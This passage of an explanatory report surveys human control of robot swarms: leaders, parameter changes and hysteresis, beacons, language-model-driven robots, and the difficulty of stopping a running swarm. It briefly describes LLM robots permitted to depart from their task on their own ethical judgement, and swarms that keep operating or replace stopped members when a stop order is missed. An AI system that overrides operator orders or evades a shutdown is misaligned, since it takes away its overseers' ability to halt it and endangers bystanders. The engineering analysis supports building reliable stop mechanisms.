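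The same experiment varied how many links away a robot could be from its nearest leader. Participants reached far fewer goals when robots could be two links away than when every robot was one link away. Allowing three or four links made no further significant difference. *Human Control of Robot Swarms with Dynamic Leaders* (Walker, Amraii and colleagues, 2014) found the same drop between one link and two in a swarm whose leaders changed during the run.

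If performance levels off, an operator might need only a few leaders rather than one beside every robot. Participants were moving the whole swarm to a point and did not need to control distant robots individually, so the contrast with the energy results is less surprising than it looks. Recognised leaders also create a security risk, because the swarm will still follow a leader that an attacker has captured.

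### Attracting and repelling

A leader can also steer other robots by repelling them. Michael Goodrich and colleagues studied swarms that follow Couzin's three-zone rules. According to Kolling and colleagues, the operator controlled either leaders, which attracted nearby robots, or "predators", which repelled them. Goodrich's team also tried "stakeholders", which respond to both the operator and their neighbours.

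*Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*, a report on this kind of swarm, finds that people could influence the group more effectively with leaders than with predators when the other robots responded to them by switching to a different behaviour. But the switch changed the group's structure, so an operator who used such a leader on a rotating ring might lose the ring. When the robots kept their normal rules, the structure could survive, but the operator needed more than one leader and the group might fragment.

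Stakeholders are a compromise, and resemble the informed individuals in Couzin's simulations. A stakeholder that gets too far ahead is pulled back towards its neighbours, so it is less likely to leave them behind, but it also carries out the operator's commands less exactly.

A robot that repels others can still be useful. Kolling and colleagues describe a small study in which the operator drove one robot that could push others away or send them in one of four directions. The swarm was significantly better at finding radiation sources with an operator than on its own.

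### Steering through a helper robot

Repulsion is most useful when the operator cannot command the group's members. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, the study in which participants asked for a hybrid of direct and automated control, examined such groups, for example birds near an airfield. Its 24 participants wore virtual reality headsets and herded 25 simulated flock members into a pen with a single sheepdog-like helper. Flock members moved away from the helper when it came close and otherwise followed their own rules.

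Participants tried two ways of controlling the helper, with 90 seconds for each scored attempt. They either steered it directly with a joystick or pressed a button to order it to circle the flock to the left or right, drive the flock towards the pen, or stop. After a button command, the helper worked out its own path. It calculated the outline of the flock and stayed outside it to avoid scattering the animals.

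On average, participants penned about 20 flock members with the commands and 10 with the joystick. They also reported a lower workload with the commands, 9.7 compared with 11.9 on a 21-point scale. Ten of the 24 still preferred the joystick, one of whom said they liked to have control over the helper at all times.

The comparison tests more than the style of control. The automated helper had the exact position of every flock member and of the pen, and it used a herding strategy that joystick users had to work out themselves. The result shows the value of building a good strategy into the helper, but a different set of commands might not have done as well. The flock was also small, and the field was flat and empty.

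Loose flocks were harder to pen under both methods. The paper describes the commands as more robust to loose flocks, but its statistical test found no reliable difference in how much performance dropped under the two methods. A single straggler could also shift the calculated centre of the flock and mislead the helper, so the researchers made the software ignore groups of fewer than three. This kept the helper with the main flock, but the ignored animals were the ones that most needed collecting. One participant suggested using several helpers so that some could round up the groups that had split off.

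### Moving links and independent followers

Symmetry in the neighbour graph limits what a leader can control, and so does the energy that control requires, which becomes a problem mainly because of the swarm's size. Both limits apply even when the links never change and every follower obeys perfectly. In real swarms, control can also fail because links break when robots move and followers may have goals of their own.

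The formula for the group's average shows how a leader can outrun its swarm. Suppose the values are positions in metres and the leader drives away at a steady speed $v$. Once the followers have matched its speed, the average gap between the leader and the $d$ followers that can sense it is $mv/d$. With 100 followers, five of them in contact with the leader, and a speed of 0.1 metres per second, the gap is 2 metres. With 1,000 followers and still five in contact, it would be 20 metres, so if the robots can sense only 4 metres, the leader will lose its followers before they reach its speed.

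The operator can avoid this by driving more slowly or using more leaders. Engineers can also let followers copy the leader's speed as well as respond to its position, so that they don't need a large gap to keep moving. The controllability theorems don't account for this failure, because they assume that the links stay the same. A swarm can be controllable at the start of a run and become uncontrollable once the leader sets off. New links can also form and make the swarm more controllable.

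Followers with their own goals cause a different problem. A drone may need to save its battery, stay near something it is watching or avoid an area it considers dangerous. In the following illustration, robots stand in a long line with the leader at one end. Each follower averages with its neighbours as before, but is also drawn back to its own preferred value, which is zero, with a weight $g$:

$$\dot{x}_i = (x_{i-1} - x_i) + (x_{i+1} - x_i) - g\,x_i$$

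If $g = 0.5$ and the leader holds a constant value, the first follower settles at half that value, the second at a quarter, the third at an eighth, and so on down the line. The tenth follower moves only a thousandth as far as the leader. The distances moved by all the followers add up to the distance moved by the leader, so if a leader with 100 followers moves 100 metres, the followers' centre shifts by one metre.

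Even the easy task of moving the group's average therefore becomes difficult in a large swarm if the followers have their own goals. The followers settle into a balance between the leader's pull and their own preferences, so waiting longer won't help, even though every link is intact. These preferences also make the swarm stable in Pasqualetti and colleagues' sense, so their exponential limit now applies directly.

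Adding leaders in proportion to the swarm helps here as well. If there are nine followers between neighbouring leaders and all the leaders move 100 metres, the followers move about 22 metres on average, however long the line is. With only one leader, the followers would have to be much more obedient to move that far. Even if $g$ were cut from 0.5 to 0.02, a leader moving 100 metres would shift the centre of 100 followers by less than seven metres.

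## What happens when the operator changes the swarm's rules or surroundings?

A leader's influence weakens as it passes along a chain of followers that have their own goals. The operator can avoid this by changing the settings of the rule every robot is running, switching the robots to a different preprogrammed behaviour, or placing a virtual beacon or scent trail for them to react to. These methods act on each robot directly, although the operator's message may still have to travel from neighbour to neighbour.

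### Small changes and a swarm's past

In the three-zone model, the same setting can produce different patterns depending on the group's past. Couzin and colleagues showed this by slowly widening and then narrowing the zone in which 100 simulated animals matched their neighbours' headings. They ran the group for 200 seconds at each width and kept the outer limit of attraction at 14 times the radius of the zone of repulsion.

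| Outer edge of the zone of orientation | While widening | While narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | Disordered cluster | Disordered cluster |
| About 1.5 to 2.5 | Ring | Flock |
| Above about 2.5 | Flock | Flock |

An operator who moves the zone's edge from 2.3 to 2.7, a change of about 3% of the animals' sensing range, can turn a ring into a flock. Moving it back to 2.3 leaves the flock as it is. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. To recover the ring, the operator has to narrow the zone below 1.5, wait for the flock to dissolve into a disordered cluster, and then widen the zone again. An operator who sees only the value 2.3 can't tell which pattern the swarm is in.

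Couzin (2009) describes a general principle that several stable group patterns can exist under exactly the same individual rules. An operator can use this principle to control a swarm. Kolling and colleagues describe simulations with settings that allowed both rings and flocks, in which simulated operator input switched the swarm between the two by driving a few of its members. Changing a ring into a flock was easier when those members influenced the others through their orientation.

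The settings that produce each pattern also depend on the group and its surroundings. In the three-zone model, smaller groups form rings over a narrower range of settings. Rings almost disappear if the animals can see all the way around, and large random errors prevent both rings and flocks. A swarm that has lost half its robots, or is flying in stronger wind, may therefore respond differently to settings that worked before. According to *The evolution of distributed sensing and collective computation in animal populations*, experiments have found that minor changes in individual behaviour, such as speed, can also cause sudden changes in real animal groups.

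### Order, disorder and group size

Physicists study such changes in a simpler model that Tamás Vicsek and colleagues published in 1995. Ginelli (2015), in *The Physics of the Vicsek Model*, sets out its rule. Every particle moves at the same constant speed. At each step it takes the average heading of all particles within a fixed radius, including itself, and adds a random error:

$$\text{new heading} = \text{average heading nearby} + \eta\,\xi$$

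Here $\xi$ is a random angle between −180 and 180 degrees, and $\eta$ is the noise level, from 0 to 1. If each particle's heading is drawn as an arrow of length 1, the measure of order is the length of the average arrow. This length is 1 if all the particles move the same way, and about $1/\sqrt{N}$ if $N$ particles move in random directions. Sixteen robots moving in random directions would score about 0.25, so a small swarm can look partly aligned by chance.

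The particles settle on a common direction, which no single particle sets, only when the noise is below a threshold. Chaté, Ginelli and colleagues put that threshold at about 0.478 for particles with an average of six neighbours (*Collective motion of self-propelled particles interacting without cohesion*, 2007). At that level, each particle's heading can be off by up to 86 degrees in either direction at every step.

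Operators rarely set the noise level, but they do set the robots' speed and spacing, which both affect the threshold for collective motion. *Fluctuation-Induced First Order Transition to Collective Motion* (2024) reports simulations in which particles that aligned with a fixed number of nearest neighbours were disordered at low density and ordered at higher density. Telling robots to spread out could therefore stop them from moving together, even if their alignment rule stays the same.

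Group size affects how abruptly order disappears. Vicsek and colleagues concluded that order fades gradually as noise rises. Chaté and colleagues also saw a smooth change with about 8,000 particles, but the change became abrupt at around 33,000, the largest size in the original work. With about 131,000 particles close to the threshold, the group kept switching between order and disorder at a constant noise level. In a three-dimensional version, they also found hysteresis, meaning that order disappeared at a higher noise level than the one at which it returned.

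Physicists disputed this result for some years. Near the threshold, ordered particles gather into dense travelling bands that appear and vanish. According to *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009), Vicsek's group considered these bands an artefact of the simulated box, where a particle leaving one side re-enters on the other. The review *Collective motion* (2010) reports later evidence from Chaté and colleagues that the jump appears at any particle speed if the group is large enough.

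Real robots don't fly in such a box, so the exact sizes don't apply to them. But engineers who test a setting on a hundred robots may see a gradual response and then find a sudden one in a much larger swarm. The swarm size at which the jump appears also depends on the type of error. Chaté and colleagues saw it with only about 8,000 particles when particles misjudged each neighbour instead of making one error in their own steering.

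A larger group may also tolerate less noise than a smaller one. This happened in the 2024 simulations when each particle aligned with the particles in adjoining territories, however far away they were. The paper advises care in interpreting these numerical results, but they suggest that sensors good enough for a small swarm may not be for a large one.

### Three settings for a drone swarm

*The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control* (Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen, 2021) simulates settings that an operator might use. A person pilots one of 37 drones, and the others position themselves relative to that drone and their two nearest neighbours. The operator can change the maximum speed, acceleration and target separation of the whole swarm. Low speed and high acceleration lock the drones into a regular hexagonal grid. High speed and low acceleration send them on complicated orbits around the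 centre, which could be useful for searching.

The effects can be counterintuitive. Suppose two drones with a top speed of 10 metres per second are meant to stay 50 metres apart. They brake only once they reach that distance, so they overshoot and swing back and forth. With an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, the gap varies between 40 and 60 metres. Halving the acceleration, which might seem gentler, widens that range to between 30 and 70 metres because the drones take longer to stop.

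An early version of the rules also produced isolated clusters, because some drones did not respond to the piloted drone. Saffre and colleagues recommend letting operators simulate a change before they make it. The simulation would need to use the swarm's current size and, because of hysteresis, start from its current state.

### While only some robots have changed

A new setting rarely reaches every robot at once. If a message passes along one link per second and the farthest robot is 30 links away, the swarm runs on a mixture of old and new settings for half a minute. Li and colleagues cite work showing that the time a swarm takes to agree on a command can vary by a factor of up to 1,000, depending on how the command spreads and what priority the robots give it.

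When some robots have a new setting and others still have the old one, the swarm can behave in a way that neither setting would produce alone. For example, robot A might still have a target separation of 5 metres while robot B has a new target of 10. Each robot corrects its distance by moving at 0.1 metres per second for every metre of error. When they are 7.5 metres apart, A moves towards B to reduce the gap, while B moves away at the same speed to increase it. The gap stays the same, and A follows B at 15 metres a minute until the new setting reaches A.

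Differences between individuals can break a larger swarm apart. When Couzin and colleagues gave individuals different speeds, turning rates and zone widths, groups tended to fragment once the differences were large enough. Operators who have just changed a setting might therefore see the swarm split and wrongly blame the new value.

Robots could store the new setting and all adopt it at an agreed time. They would need synchronised clocks, and a robot that missed the message would keep the old setting. Letting robots average their settings through consensus would be riskier. If half of a disordered three-zone group had an orientation edge of 1.2 and the other half had 2.8, they would settle on 2 and probably form a ring instead of the flock the operator asked for.

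### Do people control parameters well?

In 2015, Kolling and colleagues found systems that let operators set a swarm's radius, the spacing between robots or even drones' "personalities", such as how readily they conformed to suggestions, but they found no user studies of these controls. Such studies are still rare. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, for example, compared loose and cohesive flocks, but the experimenters, not the participants, set the cohesion.

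*Fluidic Body*, the hand-controlled fluid interface, is an exception. Opening the hand made the swarm soft enough to flow through gaps, and closing the hand made it stiff enough to push objects. Raising the hand spread the robots out, and the outline of the hand marked the area they should fill.

The researchers first ran the controller 50 times per task without a human operator. Neither the soft nor the stiff setting was best for both tasks. The soft setting got all the robots past obstacles in 98% of runs but delivered an object in only 36%, while the stiff setting got all the robots past obstacles in 70% of runs and delivered the object in 100%.

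Seventeen people then used the interface in virtual reality with 16 simulated robots. In the hardest task, they had to push an object out of the way and bring every robot through the gap within two minutes. All 17 succeeded with the fluid controller, and eight succeeded with a controller that assigned a robot to each joint of the hand. They rated the workload at 30 on a 100-point scale with the fluid controller and 63 with the other. In the two simpler tasks, the researchers found no reliable difference between the controllers in success, speed or workload.

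This is good evidence that people can use a setting when they understand what it does. Participants generally chose the setting that suited each task, even though nobody told them how to solve it. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of changing settings, because the other controller also had no force to bring stray robots back to the group. A fairer test would have compared the fluid controller with a version of it fixed at one setting.

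The study also provides little evidence about fine adjustment or large swarms. Participants switched between two presets, which is close to choosing between two behaviours. A single computer planned the robots' movements across the whole workspace. When 88 conference visitors tried the system with physical robots, their most common complaint was the delay between moving a hand and seeing the robots respond.

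### Selecting robots or placing beacons

*Human-Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) compared two control methods, behaviour switching and beacons, in a simulated foraging task. After 25 minutes of training, 32 people directed swarms of 50 to 200 robots in five-minute missions. Objects carrying information appeared at random places and lost value while no robot was collecting from them. The robots had to stay linked to a base station to send the information back.

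All participants chose from the same seven robot behaviours, including stopping, spreading out, wandering at random and heading towards a point. One group drew a rectangle around robots and assigned them a behaviour, which those robots kept wherever they went. The other group placed circular beacons, and any robot that entered a circle adopted that beacon's behaviour.

With 100 robots, participants who selected robots scored an average of 779 points, compared with 627 for those who placed beacons. A simple autonomous swarm, which wandered at random and approached any object it sensed, scored 847. On the four maps with obstacles, the averages were 719 for selection, 590 for beacons and 695 for the autonomous swarm. The table shows the percentage of available information collected on each map and includes two other autonomous swarms.

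| Map | Selection | Beacons | Random wandering only | Wandering and approaching objects | Repelling one another and approaching objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 49 | 38 | 64 | 68 | 73 |
| Two rooms | 38 | 33 | 44 | 49 | 53 |
| Scattered obstacles | 36 | 31 | 34 | 40 | 53 |
| Walls and corridors | 35 | 30 | 29 | 30 | 42 |
| Both, with no map provided | 37 | 34 | 35 | 33 | 56 |

In the open, operators did worse than robots that wandered at random and never approached an object on purpose. Participants would have collected more by leaving the robots in their starting behaviour. The task favoured automation because about 75 objects appeared in each mission and software could respond to every one it sensed. An operator using beacons would have needed about 225 actions in five minutes to do the same.

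Operators adapted better than the simple swarm in that obstacles reduced their scores less, but their scores in the open were much lower to begin with. On the last three maps, the difference between the two was not statistically reliable. Robots that repelled one another, and so spread through the space, beat the operators on every map. In this task, then, a better rule for the robots helped more than an operator did. The researchers point out that real missions can change in ways no designer anticipated, and they expect people to be most useful then.

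Operators' scores fell as the number of robots grew, even though the researchers weakened each robot's sensors to keep the swarm's overall capability about the same. The autonomous swarm's scores did not change reliably. On the two maps compared, operators' scores fell by about 0.8 points per additional robot with selection and 1.5 with beacons, or about 120 and 220 points in total from 50 robots to 200. The paper concludes that selection scales better, but its combined analysis found no reliable interaction between swarm size and method, so this difference could be due to chance.

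Each beacon instruction changed the behaviour of about 30 robots, compared with 10 for each selection. Participants whose beacons affected more robots tended to score lower. One likely reason is that a badly placed beacon keeps capturing robots until somebody removes it, while a bad selection affects only the robots inside the rectangle. Participants gave about as many instructions to larger swarms as to smaller ones, but each instruction changed the behaviour of more robots, so their control became less precise.

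Practice might narrow the gap between operators and software. One of the system's designers used selection to collect 72% of the information on the open map, slightly more than the simple swarm's average. But that was a single mission by someone who knew the system unusually well.

### Scent trails and shared maps

An operator has to know where robots are to select them, but a beacon can broadcast to an area and affect whichever robots are there. The experiment didn't test this advantage. Virtual pheromones work in a similar way but fade over time, so an operator who forgets about one does less lasting harm. Kolling and colleagues cite simulations in which operators used virtual pheromones to influence up to 50,000 robots.

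Saffre and colleagues describe a version for long patrols. The operator paints an area on a digital map, and a virtual signal builds up wherever no drone has visited recently. Drones head towards the strongest signal and remove it as they pass. To send more drones somewhere, the operator adds a large amount of signal there, which the researchers call a "honeypot". The operator's work doesn't depend on the number of drones, but every drone needs access to the shared map. If the link fails, some drones may follow an outdated map and search places that others have already covered.

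Environmental signals also give the operator little control over how many robots respond. A beacon with a 30-metre radius affects about 28 robots if there is one robot per 100 square metres, and about 57 if the swarm is twice as dense. Robots can limit the response themselves. In one of the autonomous swarms in the foraging experiment, robots called their neighbours to an object but stopped calling once ten were collecting from it.

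### When the rules are learned

An operator can understand what a zone width or a target separation does, even if they can't predict its full effect. But if a robot runs a trained neural network, its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights, and a person usually can't describe what changing one of them means. *Fluidic Body* also notes that people can't adjust a learned controller's weights intuitively.

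Designers can give such a network an extra input for the operator to set. In *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025), this input is a spoken or written task. A small model on each robot turns the command into an internal numerical state, which guides a network trained for decentralized teamwork. The operator can read the command but not the state that drives the robots. Changing "search near the river" to "search along the river" might make no difference or send the team somewhere else, and the operator has no scale for judging the size of the change.

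*CommandSwarm* (2026) translates speech or text into a behaviour tree, a readable, structured plan that sets out which actions to take and under what conditions. Before any robot acts, the software checks that the tree is well formed, screens it for safety and rejects actions that are not on an approved list. These checks can't catch an approved action that the operator didn't intend. If the system sends one tree to the whole swarm, however, every robot at least works from the same interpretation of the order.

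### When every robot interprets the order

Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2024), in *LLM2Swarm*, explored giving every robot its own large language model, which they simulated by connecting each robot to a separate copy of GPT-4o. In their demonstrations, robots surveying crops and weeds detected that their wheels had stopped working and that another robot's sensor was faulty, and they reported injured people, although nobody had told them to look for these problems. When a person told the robots in ordinary language to go somewhere else, they worked out the destination and went.

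This flexibility makes the robots harder to steer. The instructions for the crop survey let them make their own ethical decisions and depart from the task if necessary. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that the swarm isn't guaranteed to behave as intended, because the models' responses are probabilistic. The demonstrations were proofs of concept, so they don't show how often robots misunderstand an order. *LLM-Foraging* (2026) applies language models to decentralized foraging, the kind of task human operators struggled with in 2013.

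Even a low rate of misunderstanding matters in a large swarm. If each robot independently has a 99% chance of interpreting an order as the operator meant it, the chance that all of them do is 37% for 100 robots and about 0.004% for 1,000. In the larger swarm, about ten robots would misinterpret the order on average. Copies of the same model may not err independently, however. They might all misread an ambiguous order in the same way, which would keep the swarm together but send it to the wrong place. Their interpretations can still differ because each robot reads the order alongside its own sensor data and messages from its neighbours, so "stay close to the building" may mean something different to a robot that can see only one wall.

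Robots could ask the operator to clarify, as Strobel and colleagues suggest, but a thousand robots asking separately would give the operator the workload that swarms are supposed to avoid. The robots could instead agree on one interpretation and have a single robot repeat it to the operator. Reaching agreement takes time, especially on small computers. In a preliminary test, a small language model on a Raspberry Pi 5 produced 10 to 12 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. At that rate, a 60-token message takes five or six seconds, during which a drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 50 to 60 metres.

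Agreement also depends on the robots staying in contact. Strobel and colleagues warn that if a swarm splits, the conversations in the separate groups may diverge so much that the robots no longer understand one another when they meet again. The operator can restore agreement on a numerical setting by sending every robot the same number, but robots that have had different conversations may interpret the same new order differently.

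## Can a swarm be stopped once it is running?

A stop command leaves little room for interpretation, because every robot can store its exact meaning in advance. Delivering the command is harder, since the swarm has not fully stopped if even one robot misses it. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, reports that some researchers doubt whether an operator could abort a mission if a swarm began to act dangerously. She adds that in most situations operators cannot count on reliable contact with every member.

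There are five main ways to stop a swarm, and they differ most in what happens when contact fails.

| Method | What it needs | If contact fails |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast stop, sent to all robots at once | A radio path from the transmitter to every robot | Robots that miss the order carry on |
| Relayed stop, passed from robot to robot | A connected neighbour graph | Groups that have split off carry on |
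| Expiring permission, which lapses unless the operator renews it | A clock on each robot and regular renewals | Robots stop |
| Limits of area and time, fixed before launch | A clock and a reliable position estimate | The limits still apply |
| Physical interception | Enough interceptors to find and reach each robot | Interception can still work |

### One order to every robot

Suppose each robot independently has a 99% chance of hearing a broadcast order. As with misunderstood orders, the chance that every robot gets it right falls quickly as the swarm grows, but here repeating the order makes up for most of that drop.

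| Robots | All hear a single broadcast | All hear at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.999 |

Real radios can deliver far fewer than 99% of messages. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) report that eight small drones flown outdoors each received only about 60% of the messages the others sent. They calculate that five attempts give a 99% chance that at least one gets through. For a swarm of 1,000, five attempts would therefore only achieve the result at the bottom left of the table. Raising the chance that all 1,000 hear the order above 0.999 would take sixteen attempts, or about eight seconds at two attempts a second.

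If losses were independent, size would be a minor problem, because a swarm ten times larger would need only two or three more repeats of the stop command. But whatever blocks a radio signal usually blocks it for many robots at once, or for the same robot every time. *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026) lists distance, interference, signal reflections at low altitude and failed hardware among the causes of dropped links between drones. Taranta and colleagues found large dead zones among the concrete buildings where they tested their vehicles. If there is a 5% chance that some robot spends the whole emergency in such a zone, no number of repeats can raise the chance of a complete stop above 95%. A jammer is worse, because it can block every repeat for the whole swarm.

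Stopping a swarm can be difficult even in a laboratory. Researchers start and stop experiments with Kilobots, which are very small, simple robots, by sending an infrared signal from above. *Characterisation and upgrade of the communication between overhead controllers and Kilobots* reports that the signal's range depended on the surface under the robots, the light in the room and the type of LED in the transmitter.

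A separate radio channel keeps the stop command out of the swarm's ordinary traffic. Taranta and colleagues gave their operator an emergency channel for making all the drones land and switch off their motors. But it shared the 2.4 GHz range with the main network, so a jammer covering that range could have blocked both. Phillips and colleagues fitted each drone with a second, long-range radio used only for communicating with the ground.

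A separate channel for stop orders can also bypass central software. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Adams and colleagues, 2023) reports that orders to the OFFSET swarm went through the dispatcher over an LTE mobile network. A stop order sent the same way would fail if the dispatcher failed, and that failure may be why the operator wants to stop the swarm.

### Passing the order along

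Robots can relay a stop order to other robots that the operator's transmitter can't reach. Taranta and colleagues replaced their fixed access points with radios that forwarded one another's messages, so a vehicle outside a building could relay messages to one inside.

An order relayed from drone to drone takes time to cross a large swarm. In a 32-by-32 grid of 1,024 drones, each in contact only with the drones directly ahead, behind and to either side, an order that starts in one corner would need 62 hops to reach the opposite corner, 31 along each side of the grid. At half a second per hop, which is within the range of average delivery times that Phillips and colleagues measured, the last drone would receive the order after 31 seconds. At 20 metres a second, it would have flown 620 metres by then. Starting from the middle of the grid would cut the delay to 16 seconds. Quadrupling the number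 of drones would roughly double the delay.

Lost messages add to the delay. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success and drones retry every half second, the 62 hops take about 52 seconds on average along any single path. The grid has many paths, so the first copy would usually arrive sooner.

A robot that shuts down completely on hearing the order to stop can't pass it on, so robots have to keep their radios running after they stop. Stopping can also break the radio links that carry the order. Suppose two drones are flying one behind the other at 20 metres a second, 40 metres apart, with radios that reach 50 metres. The rear drone hears the order and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, while the front one flies on at the same speed. The gap grows to 50 metres in two seconds, which leaves time for only about four attempts to pass the order forward.

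If the swarm has already split, relaying can't carry an order from one part to the other. If the grid is cut down the middle, an order that starts on the left reaches only the 512 drones on that side, and repeating it doesn't help until the halves come back into range. *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) warns that the loss of one link can cascade until the whole network fails. This is most likely where one link is the only bridge between two groups. Losing a single link matters little in the grid, because messages can go around it.

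Poor radio conditions disrupt a single stop order far more than they disrupt ordinary coordination. *ROS and Buzz* (2017) describes simulations in which six drones always reached agreement, though more slowly, even when 90% of messages were lost. At that loss rate, one stop broadcast would reach all six about once in a million attempts. In the simulations of *MacroSwarm* (2024), drones still formed their patterns with 70% of messages lost, though with large errors in position. The robots keep sending their current values, so a lost message causes only a short delay. A swarm could therefore keep coordinating while many of its robots miss an operator's order to stop.

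Engineers can make a stop order more likely to get through by having each robot that has stopped keep repeating it to its neighbours. If 90% of messages are lost and a stopped robot repeats the order twice a second, a robot within range would almost certainly hear it within a minute. A forged order would also do more damage, because the robots would spread it just as persistently.

### Has every robot stopped?

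An operator who sends a stop command needs to know whether it worked. For important messages, Taranta and colleagues used negative acknowledgements. Each device numbers its messages and regularly announces the latest number, and a receiver that detects a gap requests the missing message. This saves radio time because robots that have received everything send no reply, but a robot that has lost contact altogether also sends nothing, because it can't detect that it missed a message. Their display did mark a vehicle's state as unknown after seven seconds without a status message, though a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 140 metres in that time.

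Asking every robot to confirm is better, but the replies can get lost too. Suppose an operator broadcasts the order five times to 1,000 drones, each drone answers every copy it hears, and any message in either direction has a 60% chance of arriving. About 990 drones hear the order, but the operator receives confirmation from only about 893. Of the 107 unconfirmed drones, about ten missed the order and are still running, and the operator can't tell which ten.

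The replies can also overload the network. Phillips and colleagues calculate that their drones' small computers could check messages from nearly 4,000 others in every half-second cycle, but they expect the radio network to become the bottleneck long before that. When Taranta and colleagues used their first messaging software in the field, so many radios tried to transmit at once that the network became practically unusable and did not scale beyond a few tens of vehicles. If 1,000 drones all answer immediately, their replies may block the next repeat of the stop order. Giving each drone its own moment to reply prevents this, but 1,000 replies of a hundredth of a second each take ten seconds.

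A robot should also confirm the stop order after it has reached its safe state, because a drone that acknowledges the order on receipt may still fail to land.

### A safe state in the air

A drone that cuts its motors at a height of 100 metres while flying at 20 metres a second falls for about 4.5 seconds and hits the ground some 90 metres further on, if we ignore air resistance. The operator cannot control it as it falls, so cutting the motors makes sense only when letting the drone fly on would be worse.

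A drone can stop without falling if it hovers. In the trial by Phillips and colleagues, the drones braked and held position until the ground station sent an all-clear. A drone that missed the all-clear would have kept hovering, which is a safer error than missing a stop. But a drone can hover only until its battery runs out, and fixed-wing aircraft that can't hover have to circle instead.

Landing on the spot is quick, but the drones may come down on a road or in a crowd. Flying home avoids that but creates a traffic problem, because all the drones head for the same place at once. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving every drone its own altitude for the return flight. With five metres between altitudes, 20 drones need a column 95 metres high, which is practical, but 1,000 need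 one almost five kilometres high. A large swarm would have to return in waves, and the last wave would still be in the air long after the operator gave the order.

The best safe state also depends on what has gone wrong. In the design by Giacomossi and colleagues, a drone that can no longer trust its satellite positioning lands, while one that has lost the other drones returns to base. A separate piece of hardware on each drone makes this choice and can override the software that coordinates the swarm. A stop command would be more reliable if separate hardware carried it out too, because the coordinating software may be what has failed.

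### When the others take over

A swarm can keep working when single robots fail, which makes it harder to stop if a stop command reaches only some of them. The others may treat the stopped robots as lost and take over their work.

Giacomossi and colleagues describe how this would happen in a search mission. When a drone lands in an emergency or stops communicating, the swarm's software removes it from the list of active drones and divides its search area among the others. The design allows half a second for reassigning a faulty drone's work, about as long as one hop in the relay example, so the work could pass to the next drone as fast as the stop order does. A faulty drone that can still fly may also get a less demanding job, such as relaying radio messages, so a stop command has to end the drone's current task and make it unavailable for new ones.

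Some swarms can make up for a lost robot without even detecting the loss. *Reliability- and Connectivity-Constrained Age-of-Information Optimization for UAV Swarm IoT Data Collection* (2026) simulates four drones that collect data from groups of sensors on the ground. The researchers removed one drone halfway through and kept the original targets for how often each group should be visited. The neglected groups rose in priority the longer they waited, and the three remaining drones took them over. The planner had data on the loss, but rising priorities would attract other drones even without that data. The virtual signal that Saffre and colleagues describe works this way, building up wherever no drone has been recently.

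Suppose 100 drones are searching 100 streets, and the operator orders a stop because people have gathered in ten of the streets. Ninety drones receive the order and land, including all ten above the crowded streets. The other ten drones now have 100 streets to cover, and the crowded streets will soon be among the most overdue for a search. The partial stop makes the search much slower, but it also sends the drones that missed the order towards the people the operator wanted to protect.

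Taranta and colleagues report a milder case from the field. When vehicles failed at their tasks, others had to step in, and the failures cascaded. But their system assigned tasks centrally, which they preferred partly because it gave them more control, and an operator could cancel a task. They also tested their system with another company's software, which let vehicles auction tasks among themselves. A vehicle could then take on a task even when it was out of direct contact with the command software, as long as it could reach other vehicles. Under this arrangement, cancelling a task means reaching every vehicle that might pick it up.

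One remedy is for a stopped robot to broadcast "stopped by order, do not replace me", so that its neighbours don't mistake it for one that has failed. The neighbours could also treat the message as an order to stop. Neither measure helps with robots out of range, which will detect only that their neighbours have gone silent.

### When the link to the operator fails

Every robot needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact with the operator. A rule to stop lets anyone with a strong enough jammer end the mission, while a rule to continue means that jamming leaves the swarm running without human control.

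According to Giacomossi and colleagues, the standard safety monitor for a single drone responds to a fault by making the drone loiter or ending its flight. In their own swarm design, a drone that loses contact with the other drones flies home, but if the swarm loses contact with the ground station, the drones replan among themselves and continue. This is reasonable for their example, a search for missing people over thinly populated land, where someone could die if the search stopped. It also means the operator can't stop the swarm by switching off the ground station.

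The design takes its safety targets from civil aviation. A drone must lose its command link less than once in 100,000 hours and crash out of control less than once in ten million. The design is still on paper and has not been flight-tested. Its targets also suit equipment that fails by chance, whereas a jammer can cut all the links at the most harmful moment.

*Facultative Swarming* (2026) proposes robots that normally follow a central plan but switch to decentralized coordination when central control becomes too risky or requires too many resources. Possible triggers include the loss of the human operator and a cyber-attack that corrupts the command channel. In such a system, someone who cut off the operator to stop the swarm in an emergency might instead give the robots more independence.

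Verbruggen notes that decentralized swarms attract military buyers because battlefields often lack good communications. A rule that grounds the swarm whenever contact fails gives up much of that advantage, so these buyers have a strong reason to prefer swarms that keep operating without contact.

### Permission that runs out

A running swarm can be stopped if each robot's permission to operate expires unless it is renewed. The operator's equipment sends regular renewals, and a robot that goes too long without one ends its task. The operator can therefore stop the swarm by withholding renewals, which works even if no message can reach the robots.

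Sterritt and Hinchey's *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct* proposes that spacecraft in a swarm destroy themselves unless they keep receiving a "stay alive" signal, just as living cells do without certain chemical signals. The paper applies this to a mission NASA was considering for the 2020s, in which 1,000 small spacecraft would explore the asteroid belt. A coordinating craft, called a ruler, would send the signal to worker craft and withdraw it from any worker that was damaged or causing harmful emergent behaviour. *A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety*, from the Abu Dhabi research institute TII, recommends considering Sterritt's later work on programmed death for drone swarms.

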